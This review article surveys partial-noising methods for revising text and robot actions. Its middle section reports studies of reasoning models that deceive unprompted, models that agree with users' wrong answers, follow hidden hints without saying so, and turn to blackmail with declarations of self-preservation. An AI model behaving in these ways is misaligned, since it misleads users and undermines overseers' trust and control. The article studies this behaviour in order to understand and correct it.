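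The theorem gives no guarantee if no noise level meets both conditions, and its guarantee is weak for rare behaviour. If cat stories make up 1 percent of the output, W is 99 and the bound is 71ε, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is tiny.

One of the paper's examples shows why some features last longer than others as noise increases. Suppose two equally likely texts differ in n words, and each word is blanked out with probability t. It becomes impossible to tell which text was the original only if all n differing words are blanked, which happens with probability tⁿ. At t = 0.9, that probability is 90 percent if the texts differ in one word but only 12 percent if they differ in 20. At t = 0.99, the probability for 20 words rises to 82 percent. A feature that appears in many places therefore survives until almost everything else is gone, then disappears quickly.

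The order in which features settle also depends on the kind of noise. In a left-to-right model, features settle in the order of the text. Li, Karan and Chen show that one can construct any order by choosing which positions to blank out first. Whether one feature can change without another therefore depends partly on how the noise is added.

The theory was first tested on an exercise with five blanks, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to make choices such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship. The chance of getting the same answers back rose in steps, exactly where each choice first became clear from the text.

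The main experiment tested Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 on seven benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning. For 400 questions from each benchmark, the team cut the model's answer at a series of points, had the model finish it 100 times from each point, and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. They counted a rise of more than 50 percentage points in that rate between neighbouring cuts as a critical window. On the MATH benchmark, a minority of each model's answers had one (42.2 percent for Llama, 30.2 percent for Phi-3 and 16.6 percent for Qwen).

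Answers with a window were less accurate for every model and benchmark, by between 3 and 73 percentage points. Easy questions end up in the group without windows, so this gap is not evidence that windows cause mistakes. If a question is so easy that a model always answers it correctly, the chance of getting the same answer is near 100 percent even with nothing kept, which leaves no room for a jump. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, had no consistent effect on how often windows appeared.

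### Does honesty have its own window?

Honesty might behave like the class of a picture, in which case weak noise would leave it unchanged and noise strong enough to change it would also erase the task. Alternatively, honesty might be determined within its own range of noise levels, and one could then add just enough noise to let it change while keeping most of the work. Language models have an advantage because the task is in the prompt, which stays intact. Even rewriting the whole answer preserves the task, though it discards the reasoning done so far.

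In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for such a window in four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They built five situations in which deception is advantageous, including a card game with bluffing, a used-car sale and investment advice given on commission, and never instructed the models to deceive. They cut the reasoning after a sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times and counted the deceptive outcomes. If one sentence changed the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment.

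| Model | Deceptive answers with a commitment | Average position | Honest answers with a commitment | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The positions are measured from the start of the reasoning. In these cases, cutting the reasoning just before the commitment would typically keep more than half of it and make an honest ending much more likely again. But in three of the four models, most deceptive answers contained no sentence with such a commitment.

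The study also kept only situations in which the same model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. This shows that honesty can vary while the task stays fixed, but having a model rewrite its answer would not help in situations where it deceives every time. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze game, for example, any advice that strayed from a shortest route counted as deception, though some of it may have been a mistake.

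Results for related traits are mixed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used a similar method to study sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a science question that the model could normally get right. In one 8-billion-parameter model, 87 percent of the sycophantic answers contained a sentence that changed the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, compared with 13 percent of the correct answers. These sentences were most common 5 to 15 percent of the way through the reasoning, so cutting the reasoning off before them would keep very little of it.

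A single sentence probably did not determine the answer in most cases. Duszenko found 1,462 sentences that pushed the model this strongly toward the wrong answer, in 509 conversations. That is almost three per conversation on average, so in some conversations the chance of a correct answer must have dropped sharply, recovered and dropped again. This fits Duszenko's other finding, that sycophancy builds up gradually as the model writes.

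*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of gradual influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning and had the model continue. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. For a bias like this, there is no good place to cut off the reasoning, because each additional sentence kept adds a little more of the bias.

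Cutting a sentence can also fail because the model writes the same thing again. When Macar and colleagues removed individual sentences in a scenario where models resorted to blackmail, the content often came back later in the reasoning. Sentences that laid out the plan were hard to remove permanently but had the largest effect once they were, while declarations of self-preservation were easy to remove and made almost no difference.

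The evidence therefore only partly supports separability. In some answers honesty has its own window, but in many others it shifts gradually or shows no sharp change. All of these experiments cut text from the end, so they don't show whether blanking out words or adding Gaussian noise would separate honesty from the task.

A window in the text also need not correspond to a decision inside the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which a user asks a language model which number it had picked. If the conversation up to that point is the same in every run, the model's state is also the same, and different answers can only come from the random choice of tokens at the end. The model had not secretly picked a different number in each run. Similarly, a sentence that tips an answer into deception may be the result of chance, in a model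 that was equally prone to deceive all along.

Noising a model's outputs and denoising them exactly with the same model gives back the original distribution, so a model that deceives in 30 percent of its answers will, on average, deceive in 30 percent of the rewritten ones. Cutting an individual answer at the right place gives the model another chance to answer honestly, but to make its answers more honest overall, someone has to train the denoiser on better examples or select among the results.

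## Partial noising of written text

A denoiser trained on better text can repair a draft only after noise is added to the draft. Adding noise is harder for text than for pictures, because a pixel can become slightly redder but a word like "refund" has no slightly noisier version. Researchers mainly use three methods: replacing some of the words with blanks, cutting off the end of the text, and turning the text into a list of numbers and adding Gaussian noise to them. The experiments on thresholds used the first two.

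Each kind of noise damages a draft differently. Gaussian noise blurs the whole text a little. Masking replaces some words with blanks and leaves the rest unchanged. Cutting keeps the beginning and discards everything after it.

Masking also fixes the number of slots, so a repair can't easily make a sentence longer. *DIFFUSER* (Reid, Hellendoorn and Neubig, 2022) avoided this by using random edits as noise. In its usual setting, 60 percent of the edit operations left text unchanged, 20 percent replaced it, and the rest inserted or deleted text. The model learned to undo the edits, and it could also start from another model's draft.

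### Detoxifying text with Gaussian noise

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *EdiText*, applied the *SDEdit* procedure to text almost unchanged. Their system works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the text, whatever its length, into 32 vectors of 64 numbers each.
2. A program adds Gaussian noise to these numbers, using the same formula as the joystick copilot. The user chooses how far to go, up to step 250, where nothing but noise is left.
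3. A diffusion model removes the noise, given a label such as "non-toxic" for the kind of text to produce.
4. A decoder turns the numbers back into words, so the result can be longer or shorter than the original.

The diffusion model was trained on a dataset of toxic and harmless answers to questions. The label selects which group serves as the reference distribution. Lee and colleagues kept 1,000 examples for testing. They edited toxic answers with the non-toxic label and harmless answers with the toxic one.

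The table gives average toxicity according to OpenAI's moderation tool, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap with the original is the SacreBLEU score, which counts shared words and phrases and is 100 for identical texts.

| Noise step | Toxic originals: toxicity | Toxic originals: overlap | Harmless originals: toxicity | Harmless originals: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.810 | 100 | 0.001 | 100 |
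| 125 | 0.813 | 72.9 | 0.005 | 71.3 |
| 150 | 0.790 | 58.8 | 0.015 | 58.1 |
| 175 | 0.576 | 34.7 | 0.103 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0.105 | 7.6 | 0.553 | 10.0 |
| 225 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.8 |

By step 125, the toxic answers had lost more than a quarter of their overlap but were no less toxic. More than half of the total fall in toxicity came between steps 175 and 200, when most of the remaining wording disappeared. The theory of thresholds would predict roughly this pattern if toxicity behaves like the class of a picture, although averages can't show whether individual texts changed suddenly.

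A good edit can have low overlap with the original, since an answer made up mostly of insults has to lose most of its words. But at step 225 the system is essentially writing new text. BERTScore, which is meant to measure similarity of meaning, barely reflects this change. It fell from 0.960 at step 150 to 0.865 at step 200, and was still 0.847 at step 225, where the texts had almost no wording in common.

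The right half of the table shows that the method works in both directions. With the label reversed, it made harmless answers toxic about as readily as it had cleaned up toxic ones, and at step 225 the altered answers scored higher for toxicity than the dataset's original toxic answers. One polite reply ended with "Thank you for bringing that up." At step 125, the only change was that "that" became "it". At step 200 it ended with "Shame on you for bringing it up", and at step 225 the whole reply had become a rant about a Barbie doll.

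### Is noise better than asking for a rewrite?

Lee and colleagues compared their system with ParaGuide, a diffusion model steered by a toxicity classifier, and with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model prompted to rewrite the text.

ParaGuide and Qwen gave the user little control. Increasing ParaGuide's steering strength fifty-fold lowered toxicity only from 0.446 to 0.335. Qwen's output scored 0.347 with an ordinary request and 0.359 when Qwen was told to edit "as much as possible". EdiText, by contrast, covers almost the whole range from no change to a completely new text.

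Whether EdiText edits better than Qwen depends on how one measures the amount of original text kept. The paper's trade-off curves use Hamming distance, which compares two texts position by position, and EdiText does well on them. At step 200 it changed about as many positions as Qwen (28.9 against 27.2) and left much less toxicity. Qwen did better when measured by overlap. Its edits had an overlap score of 31.1 and toxicity of 0.347, while EdiText's, at a similar overlap of 34.7, still had toxicity of 0.576. Overlap is probably the fairer measure here, because inserting one word at the start of a text shifts every later position and so inflates the Hamming distance.

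Qwen also worked better in one direction than the other. When asked to make harmless answers toxic, it produced text that scored 0.002, presumably because its developers had trained it not to write abuse.

The noise setting is coarse, so Lee and colleagues added a finer control. At each denoising step, their diffusion model receives its previous prediction of the finished text as an extra input, a technique called *self-conditioning*. The finer method starts from pure noise but replaces that prediction with the original text's encoding from step 250 down to a step the user chooses. Stopping at step 175 instead of step 25 lowered toxicity from 0.117 to 0.024 and overlap from 14.9 to 4.2. ParaGuide's weakest setting also had an overlap of 14.9, but its toxicity was 0.446.

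The two controls also work together. Noising the polite reply to step 225 normally erased it, but nearly all its sentence structure survived when the model also received the original as its guess for most of the denoising. The denoiser can therefore get information about the original from its guess as well as from the noised sample. The reference data determines the rest, as it did with *SDEdit*'s portraits. With the finer control at a loose setting, the same reply became an attack on Muslims, whom the original never mentioned.

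In a separate test on emails from the energy company Enron, 52 people rated how well negative rewrites preserved the meaning of the originals. EdiText scored 2.78 out of 5 and Qwen 2.54, with overlapping margins of error. Qwen was the largest system in the comparison, with only half a billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a large model could edit, by noise or by instruction, though it is good evidence about how noise affects text.

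### Masking words and filling them in

Masked diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter Dream, learn by filling in blanks in text. They write an answer by starting with only blanks and filling in several at each step. To revise a draft, a program blanks out part of it and the model fills in that part again.

With this noise, unlike Gaussian noise, the model treats every word still visible as evidence, including the wrong ones. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, Yao (2026) gave a model the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [M] Tower", where M is a blank. A concrete word at X sharply changed the model's guess about the tower. If the word at X is wrong, the model tends to fill the blank with text that agrees with the mistake.

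The usual training makes it harder for a model to correct its errors. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) points out that LLaDA's training only scores predictions for masked words, and that its standard procedure never changes a word after filling it in. Even without that rule, the model tends to keep its own errors, which the paper calls "preservation bias". The model can correct an error only if something first masks the incorrect word.

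Yao's method does this without further training. After each step, a program checks the probability that the model assigns to each word already in place. It masks words with a probability below 0.7 so that later steps can fill them in again. To prevent endless loops, it masks no position more than three times and no more than half of the eligible positions at once.

The alternative is to overwrite a suspicious word immediately, as the model LLaDA2.1 does when it gives a different word a probability above 0.5. This can miss obvious errors. In a sentence about medicine, the model gave the wrong verb, "eat", a probability of 0.41 and the right one, "take", 0.25. Overwriting did nothing because no other word was more probable than "eat", whereas Yao's rule would mask "eat" and have the model predict the word again.

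The 16-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.1 produced these results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Compute is the number of times the network runs per word or word piece written.

| Correction method | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| Overwriting (the model's own method) | 89.54% | 0.26 |
| Masking words with low probability | 91.13% | 0.58 |
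| Masking at random, up to 3 times per word | 89.76% | 1.35 |
| Masking at random, up to 8 times per word | 91.28% | 2.88 |

Of these methods, random masking is the most similar to partial noising of images, since it ignores where the errors are. It works, but takes about five times as much computation to match the targeted version, because it keeps masking correct words and then has to restore them.

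Yao's method beat overwriting on 15 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins, but needed two to three times as many runs of the network. The largest gain was 3.66 percentage points on a programming test, or six more problems solved out of 164.

These results all came from a model already trained to correct itself. On GSM8K, the original LLaDA gained only 0.08 points and Dream lost 0.30. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similarly weak results for WINO, another masking method. WINO's average gains over the best results of a faster decoder were about 0.4 percent on LLaDA and 0.5 percent on Dream, small compared with the statistical error. The gains shrank further when the paper accounted for actual running time.

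A separate component for evaluating words may help. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025) describes adding about 250 million parameters to a frozen 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and training them on roughly 100,000 Python problems to score the quality of each word.

For alignment, the main limitation of masking by probability is that the model corrects itself toward its own distribution. Masking can catch a clumsy verb because the model assigns it a low probability, but it may not catch a lie that is fluently written. The 17 benchmarks cover mathematics, code, science, reasoning and following instructions, so they don't test honesty or harm.

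### Between a blurred word and a blank

Gaussian noise and masking are less different than they look. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization*, represent each word as a vector x of length 1 and noise it as

$$z = \gamma x + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and γ is the ratio of signal to noise. At γ = 0 the vector z is zero whatever the word was, which makes it a blank. As γ grows, z identifies the word more and more clearly. To noise a word further, from γ down to a smaller γ′, a program multiplies z by γ′/γ and adds fresh noise with variance γ′(1 − γ′/γ). Going from 4 to 1, for example, means dividing z by 4 and adding noise with variance 0.75. Wu and colleagues call this a "partial remask".

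Each word can have its own noise level, and one denoiser can handle them all. Because all the word vectors have the same length, the best possible guess at the text depends only on the noised vectors, so the denoiser does not need the noise levels as input. In principle, a program could add a little noise to a doubtful word, replace an offensive one entirely with noise, and leave the rest unchanged. Wu and colleagues used separate noise levels to improve text generation, and a natural next experiment is to repair a flawed draft this way.

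### Correcting a whole answer at once

*DiffPO* treats the five candidates that the reward model ranked below the best one as "noisy" answers, instead of using Gaussian noise or blanks. Chen and colleagues took the candidates from different models and used them to train a separate language model as a corrector. At each position in a worse answer, training pushed the corrector's prediction of the next word toward the one it would make at the same position in the best answer. A second part of the training kept the corrector able to write the best answer in the normal way.

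In use, another model writes a draft and the corrector revises all the words in parallel, repeating the revision as needed. The corrector needs only the text of the draft, so it also works with models available only through a paid service.

The table shows how much of the draft's quality remains, measured by how often GPT-4, as judge, chose an answer over the benchmark's standard one, adjusted for length.

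| Model that wrote the draft | Draft | After 2-billion-parameter corrector | After 9-billion-parameter corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.5% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% | 43.7% | 55.1% |

The drafts differ by 36 percentage points. After the smaller corrector revises them, the answers differ by less than 5, and the two best drafts get worse. The quality of the final answer depends mainly on the corrector, as it would with partial noising at a high blending strength. In another test, a corrector built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model revised drafts by that same model, and the win rate fell from 36.8 to 36.4 percent.

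Chen and colleagues also report higher harmlessness scores, such as a rise from 0.91 to 0.98 for one version of Llama 3. However, the same reward model chose the training targets and produced these scores, so they are a weak test of whether the answers are safer.

### Training on unfinished reference answers

Cutting off the end of a reference answer can help in training by making a hard problem solvable. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes a group of attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the words in successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

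Small models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that all eight attempts failed on nearly half the problems in a batch. To address this, they reveal part of an expert's solution. They divide the solution into ten parts and first give the model half of them, from the beginning. If all the continuations fail, they reveal more, and if all succeed, they reveal less, until some succeed and others fail. The reward depends on the final answer, and the training update applies only to the words the model wrote itself.

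This helps because the model has fewer steps to get right. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it is given the first eight steps, it succeeds once in four attempts.

The expert's solution can help even when the model could not imitate it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a student that moves at random along a line of K positions, one position at a time, while the expert covers the line in T long jumps. The student can't copy the jumps, so it learns nothing from imitation, and reaching the far end unaided takes on the order of K² moves. But it can start from the expert's last stop before the end and learn to finish from there, then start from the stop before that, and so on. They prove that the student can then succeed with high probability in attempts whose length is on the order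 of K²/T.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BREAD reached 64.7 percent accuracy on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. It reached 47.5 percent with reinforcement learning alone and 53.7 percent when fine-tuning on all the expert solutions came first. BREAD matched the best competing method after a quarter of the training steps and used expert solutions for only 36.7 percent of the problems. Partial answers gave no advantage on an easier benchmark, where the same model scored 84.3 percent with BREAD and 84.6 percent with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

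*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2025) uses a simpler scheme called Prefix-RFT. In each group of attempts, one begins with the opening of a reference answer and the others start from scratch. Early in training this opening is nearly the whole answer, and later it can range from very short to nearly complete.

If a completed answer scores above its group's average, Prefix-RFT makes the borrowed opening more likely as well as the continuation. Reference words can be so unlike the model's own that they would dominate the training, so Huang and colleagues train on only the 20 percent of them where the model is most uncertain what comes next. When they used the opening only as a hint, without training on it, performance fell to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. BREAD does well without training on its hints, perhaps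 because it searches for a useful hint length each time.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 percent on mathematics benchmarks. The same model averaged 44.1 percent after fine-tuning on the references, 45.5 percent after reinforcement learning, and 48.2 percent after both in sequence. In a smaller test on programming, Prefix-RFT beat reinforcement learning by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

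Prefix-RFT loses little performance when its references come from a weaker model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 41.1 percent with references from DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, and 39.8 percent with references from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning without references averaged 30.0 percent. With 1 percent of the references, Prefix-RFT still averaged 37.6 percent.

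The check on the final answer probably explains much of this tolerance, because training makes an opening less likely when it leads to below-average results. This protection depends on how accurate the check is. Huang and colleagues worked mainly with problems whose answers a program can verify, and left open-ended writing and unreliable rewards to future work. If the judge of an essay or a piece of advice scores flattery highly, the same procedure would reinforce a flattering opening.

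## Partial noising of actions in shared control

Robot control is a cleaner test of partial noising than text, because we can check whether a spacecraft landed on its pad without having to judge wording. In *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, a person (the pilot) and a program (the copilot) steer a machine together. The copilot usually has no direct information about where the pilot wants to go. Many earlier systems guessed the goal from a fixed list, such as the objects on a table that an arm could grasp. Others learned to assist by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each task and so many practice runs that a program has to stand in for the pilot. Yoneda and colleagues built a copilot that needs only demonstrations.

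The goal is removed from the demonstrations before training, so the denoiser learns which commands skilled pilots give at a certain position and speed, whatever their destination. In use, the copilot partly noises and then denoises each of the pilot's commands, and a parameter γ sets the blending strength. It adds no noise to the machine's state, so the denoiser always has the exact position and speed. Training doesn't involve the pilot being assisted, so one copilot can work with many different pilots.

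### How much the copilot helps

Yoneda and colleagues ran hundreds of flights with damaged versions of an expert program as pilots. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, the "noisy" pilot replaced 30 percent of the expert's commands with random ones, and the "laggy" pilot repeated its previous command 85 percent of the time. The landing pad moved from flight to flight, and only the pilot received its position. As a check, they also tested an inactive pilot, which sent no thrust commands and had no information about the pad.

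| Pilot | Success without help | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.67% | 68.00% | 29.00% |
| Laggy | 21.33% | 75.00% | 26.33% |
| Expert | 77.67% | 78.67% | 29.33% |
| Inactive | 0% | 27.00% | 28.00% |

Each figure comes from 300 flights. At γ = 0.4 the laggy pilot's crash rate also fell, from 76.67 to 9.67 percent. With no guidance, the copilot reaches the right pad in more than a quarter of flights (bottom row). The noisy and laggy pilots did far better, so their commands must have carried useful information about the goal through the noise.

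The evidence from people is less clear. Seventeen participants each made ten test flights with the copilot and ten without it, and weren't told which were which. With the copilot, their successful landings rose from 3 in 170 flights (1.76 percent) to 55 (32.35 percent). But the inactive program achieved 27 percent with the copilot and crashed in 19.00 percent of flights, compared with 61.18 percent for people. Much of the human gain could therefore have come from the copilot flying the craft by itself, although the conditions may have differed. In a related task, where the craft had to reach a point in the air, people's success rate rose from 17.06 to 34.71 percent.

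Fourteen other people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts while watching a video feed. The copilot raised their success rate from 89 to 100 percent and cut the average attempt from 209 steps to 144. They rated it above unaided control on every quality except "responsive". Yoneda and colleagues suspect this was because the copilot strongly corrected movements that led away from both posts, which made people feel that it was overriding them.

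### Why success peaks and then falls

At γ = 1, every pilot in the table, including the expert, succeeds in less than 30 percent of flights because almost nothing remains of the pilot's command. The copilot then follows the mix of goals in the demonstrations, as in the earlier test with goals on the left and right. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a block into one of two zones, the expert's block ended up in the correct zone in 51 percent of trials at γ = 1 and in the wrong zone in about 43 percent.

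Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, describes each cluster of demonstrated commands as loosely representing an intention. Suppose skilled pilots send −1 to go left and +1 to go right, equally often, and a person who wants to go left sends −0.6. A perfect denoiser always returns −1 or +1, but the noise affects which one. For a given draw of noise ε, the log-odds of going left are

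$$1.2\,r + 2\sqrt{r}\,\epsilon, \qquad r = \frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

where $\bar\alpha$, from the noising formula, falls as noise increases. Averaged over the noise, the chance of going left is about 96 percent when $\bar\alpha$ is 0.9, 68 percent when it is 0.5 and 53 percent when it is 0.1. The output is a skilled command every time, even when it goes the wrong way.

A real copilot leaves clumsy commands nearly unchanged when too little noise is added, and loses the pilot's intended direction while fixing the clumsiness when too much is added. Success peaks in between, at a γ of about 0.4 in Lunar Lander and 0.2 in block pushing. At 0.2, the noisy pilot's success in block pushing rose from 62.33 to 75.67 percent and the laggy pilot's from 42.00 to 74.33 percent, while the expert's fell from 99.00 to 94.67 percent. The expert's failures at this setting were all timeouts rather than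 pushes into the wrong zone. The best γ therefore depends on the pilot's skill as well as the task.

The method assumes that the demonstrations include whatever the pilot wants, so gaps in them also cause errors. If no recording shows a landing near the right-hand edge, the denoiser will tend to treat steering there as a mistake. *SDEdit*'s distance bound, which Yoneda and colleagues cite, doesn't prevent this. Skilled pilots also seldom get into the positions that poor pilots do, so the denoiser has few examples where help is most urgent. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that this matters less in practice because each corrected command tends to keep the machine near positions in the demonstrations.

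### Correcting a command without adding noise

In the example with −1 and +1, the direction is lost because the added noise is random. Sun and colleagues left the noise out. Their copilot treats the pilot's command as an already noisy version of a skilled command, and the blending strength sets the assumed noise level.

The copilot then follows a fixed path from the command to a skilled one. To save time, the team trained a second network, a *consistency model*, to predict the end of the path in a single run. In Lunar Lander, this takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 19 for partial noising.

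In the example above, −0.6 now always becomes −1, because the path can't cross the midpoint. Sun and colleagues say that their method guarantees the nearest expert command, but this doesn't hold in general. If going right were ten times as common in the demonstrations, a weak command to the left could still end up on the right when the assumed noise is high.

The table compares the two methods using simulated pilots. The "slow" pilot sends the expert's command at about half strength.

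| Task | Pilot | No help | Partial noising | Consistency model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Noisy | 26.00% | 55.67% | 85.00% |
| Lunar Lander | Slow | 75.33% | 92.67% | 80.33% |
| Inserting a peg | Noisy | 24.00% | 28.33% | 71.67% |
| Plugging in a charger | Noisy | 17.00% | 0% | 36.67% |

The charger has half a millimetre of clearance. Sun and colleagues tried ten noise schedules for partial noising on this task and none produced a success, so partial noising did worse than no assistance. These experiments used 200,000 recorded steps per task, compared with 10 million in the original Lunar Lander work, and partial noising might do better with more data.

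Partial noising did better with the slow pilot, perhaps because a weak command is already close to some gentle expert command, so a method that moves it to a nearby expert command would leave it too weak.

A second version of the copilot estimates where the pilot's command would take the machine next and gives that direction to the denoiser. Success then stays roughly level as the blending strength rises past its best value. The denoiser receives information about the pilot's intention separately, much as EdiText's denoiser received the original text as a guess. The estimate depends on the quality of the command, though, and Sun and colleagues report that this version's performance can get worse when the pilot is very unreliable.

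Ten people tried this version on a real robot arm, inserting pegs while watching through a side camera. They succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts with it and 66.7 percent without. The team left partial noising out of this study because they found no setting that worked reliably, despite extensive tuning.

### When demonstrations are not enough

*Diffusion-SAFE* applies partial noising to a short driving plan rather than a single command. A model trained on ordinary driving, mistakes included, predicts 15 ways the driver might continue over the next three seconds. If more than half of these would leave the track or hit an obstacle, a copilot trained on careful driving begins to take over. It first noises the driver's predicted plan to 30 percent of full strength and denoises it. It then raises the noise strength each time it replans until it has full control.

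The system also uses a map to nudge the plan away from obstacles and the edge of the track at every denoising step. The researchers tested what each part of the system contributed in a simulated racing game. They counted a handover as successful if the car stayed on the track and clear of obstacles throughout, and they measured abruptness as the average change from one command to the next.

| Method of handover | Success | Abruptness |
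|---|---|---|
| Partial noising with the map | 93.0% | 0.08 |
| Sudden switch to the copilot, with the map | 89.0% | 0.52 |
| Partial noising without the map | 84.0% | 0.09 |
| Averaging the two sets of commands | 76.0% | 0.23 |

Averaging did worst, since the average of two safe turns can point straight at an obstacle. Partial noising mainly made the handover smoother, while the map improved safety more. The researchers had discarded every demonstration with a collision or a departure from the track, yet 16 percent of handovers failed when the copilot relied on the demonstrations alone. Adding an explicit definition of a safe position prevented more than half of those failures. This weakens one of the main attractions of blending, that nobody has to define good behaviour formally.

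The full system succeeded in 87.0 percent of handovers on a real model car. In simulation, most failures came from starting too late on sharp bends. Others happened early in a handover, when the blending strength was low and there were too few denoising steps for the map to correct a very bad plan.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) make more use of explicit goals in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. They use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a *residual copilot*, which adds a small adjustment to the pilot's command. The copilot is rewarded for finishing the task and penalised for excessive force. It trains with a simulated pilot that replays commands from less than five minutes of recordings of people.

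For comparison, the team built diffusion copilots, which denoise an action while steering it toward the pilot's command. This procedure is closely related to partial noising but not the same. The hardest test was threading a nut onto a bolt. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure progress through the task over 1,000 simulated trials.

| Pilot | No copilot | Diffusion copilot | Residual copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
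| Expert | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Laggy expert | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Replayed human commands | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The diffusion copilot helped the weakest of these pilots and hurt the other two. The expert and the copilot had learned from the same 2,000 successful runs, yet together they scored less than half as much as the expert alone. Threading a nut requires steady rotation around one axis, so a small deviation can undo a good movement. On easier tasks, the copilot lowered the expert's score much less, from 0.99 to 0.94 when fitting a gear and from 0.99 to 0.90 when inserting a peg.

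Demonstration quality also mattered a great deal. The expert's score for fitting a gear dropped to 0.62 with a diffusion copilot trained on the short recordings of people.

The comparison favours the residual copilot in some ways. It learned from a reward, and it scored best with the pilot it had trained with. The team also tested the diffusion copilots only in simulation, whereas sixteen people used the residual copilot on a real arm. But the harm to the expert doesn't depend on these advantages, and it is consistent with the smaller loss that Yoneda and colleagues found in block pushing.

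### Steering a robot by running its generator backwards

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, use a much larger model as the denoiser. The model is a *generalist policy*, trained on recordings of many robot tasks to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a policy often fails at an unfamiliar task even though it can make all the movements the task requires. In their method, a person, or a model that reads images and text, supplies a crude direction such as "left". They call this the "reference action", but it serves as the starting sample, and the reference data are the recordings that trained the policy.

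The policy is a flow model. It starts from random noise at time 0 and reaches an action at time 1 by repeating

$$a_{t+h} = a_t + h\,v(a_t,t)$$

where v is the velocity that the network computes and h is the length of a step. *Flow Reversal Steering* first runs this process backwards, starting from the crude action:

$$a_{t-h} = a_t - h\,v(a_t,t)$$

This gives a noise vector, from which the policy then generates an action in the usual way. No random noise enters at any point.

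If the steps were infinitely small, the forward run would retrace the backward run exactly and return the crude action unchanged. All of the correction comes from the errors that large steps introduce. The one-dimensional example used for pictures shows how this can work. The reference distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, the starting sample is 4, and the exact velocity is

$$v(a,t) = \frac{2t-1}{t^2+(1-t)^2}\,a$$

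With two steps in each direction, the backward run takes 4 to 2 and the forward run takes 2 to 1. The final value is 3.09 with ten steps in each direction and 3.90 with a hundred. Partial noising to the halfway point would give 2 on average, with random spread.

In this example the errors always pull toward the mean. For learned policies, Tang and colleagues only conjecture that the errors push actions toward more probable ones. They tested the idea on an artificial problem with four clusters of actions in seven dimensions. Fewer steps moved the actions further and made them more probable under the reference distribution, so the number of steps is a kind of blending strength. They used ten steps in their main experiments.

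Tang and colleagues argue that partial noising is hard to tune because it is so sensitive to the amount of noise. They compared it with Flow Reversal Steering on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 choosing the directions. On 42 of the tasks, the unaided policy succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Flow Reversal Steering raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of these 42 tasks, and partial noising did so on 4. A third method, which generated 16 actions and picked the one closest to the suggested direction, did so on 3.

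The comparison tested partial noising at only one noise level, halfway between the action and pure noise, so it doesn't show that the method is sensitive to that level. A better setting might have narrowed the gap. The failures with the charger and the real pegs are stronger evidence that tuning is a problem, because they came after repeated attempts by people who knew the method well.

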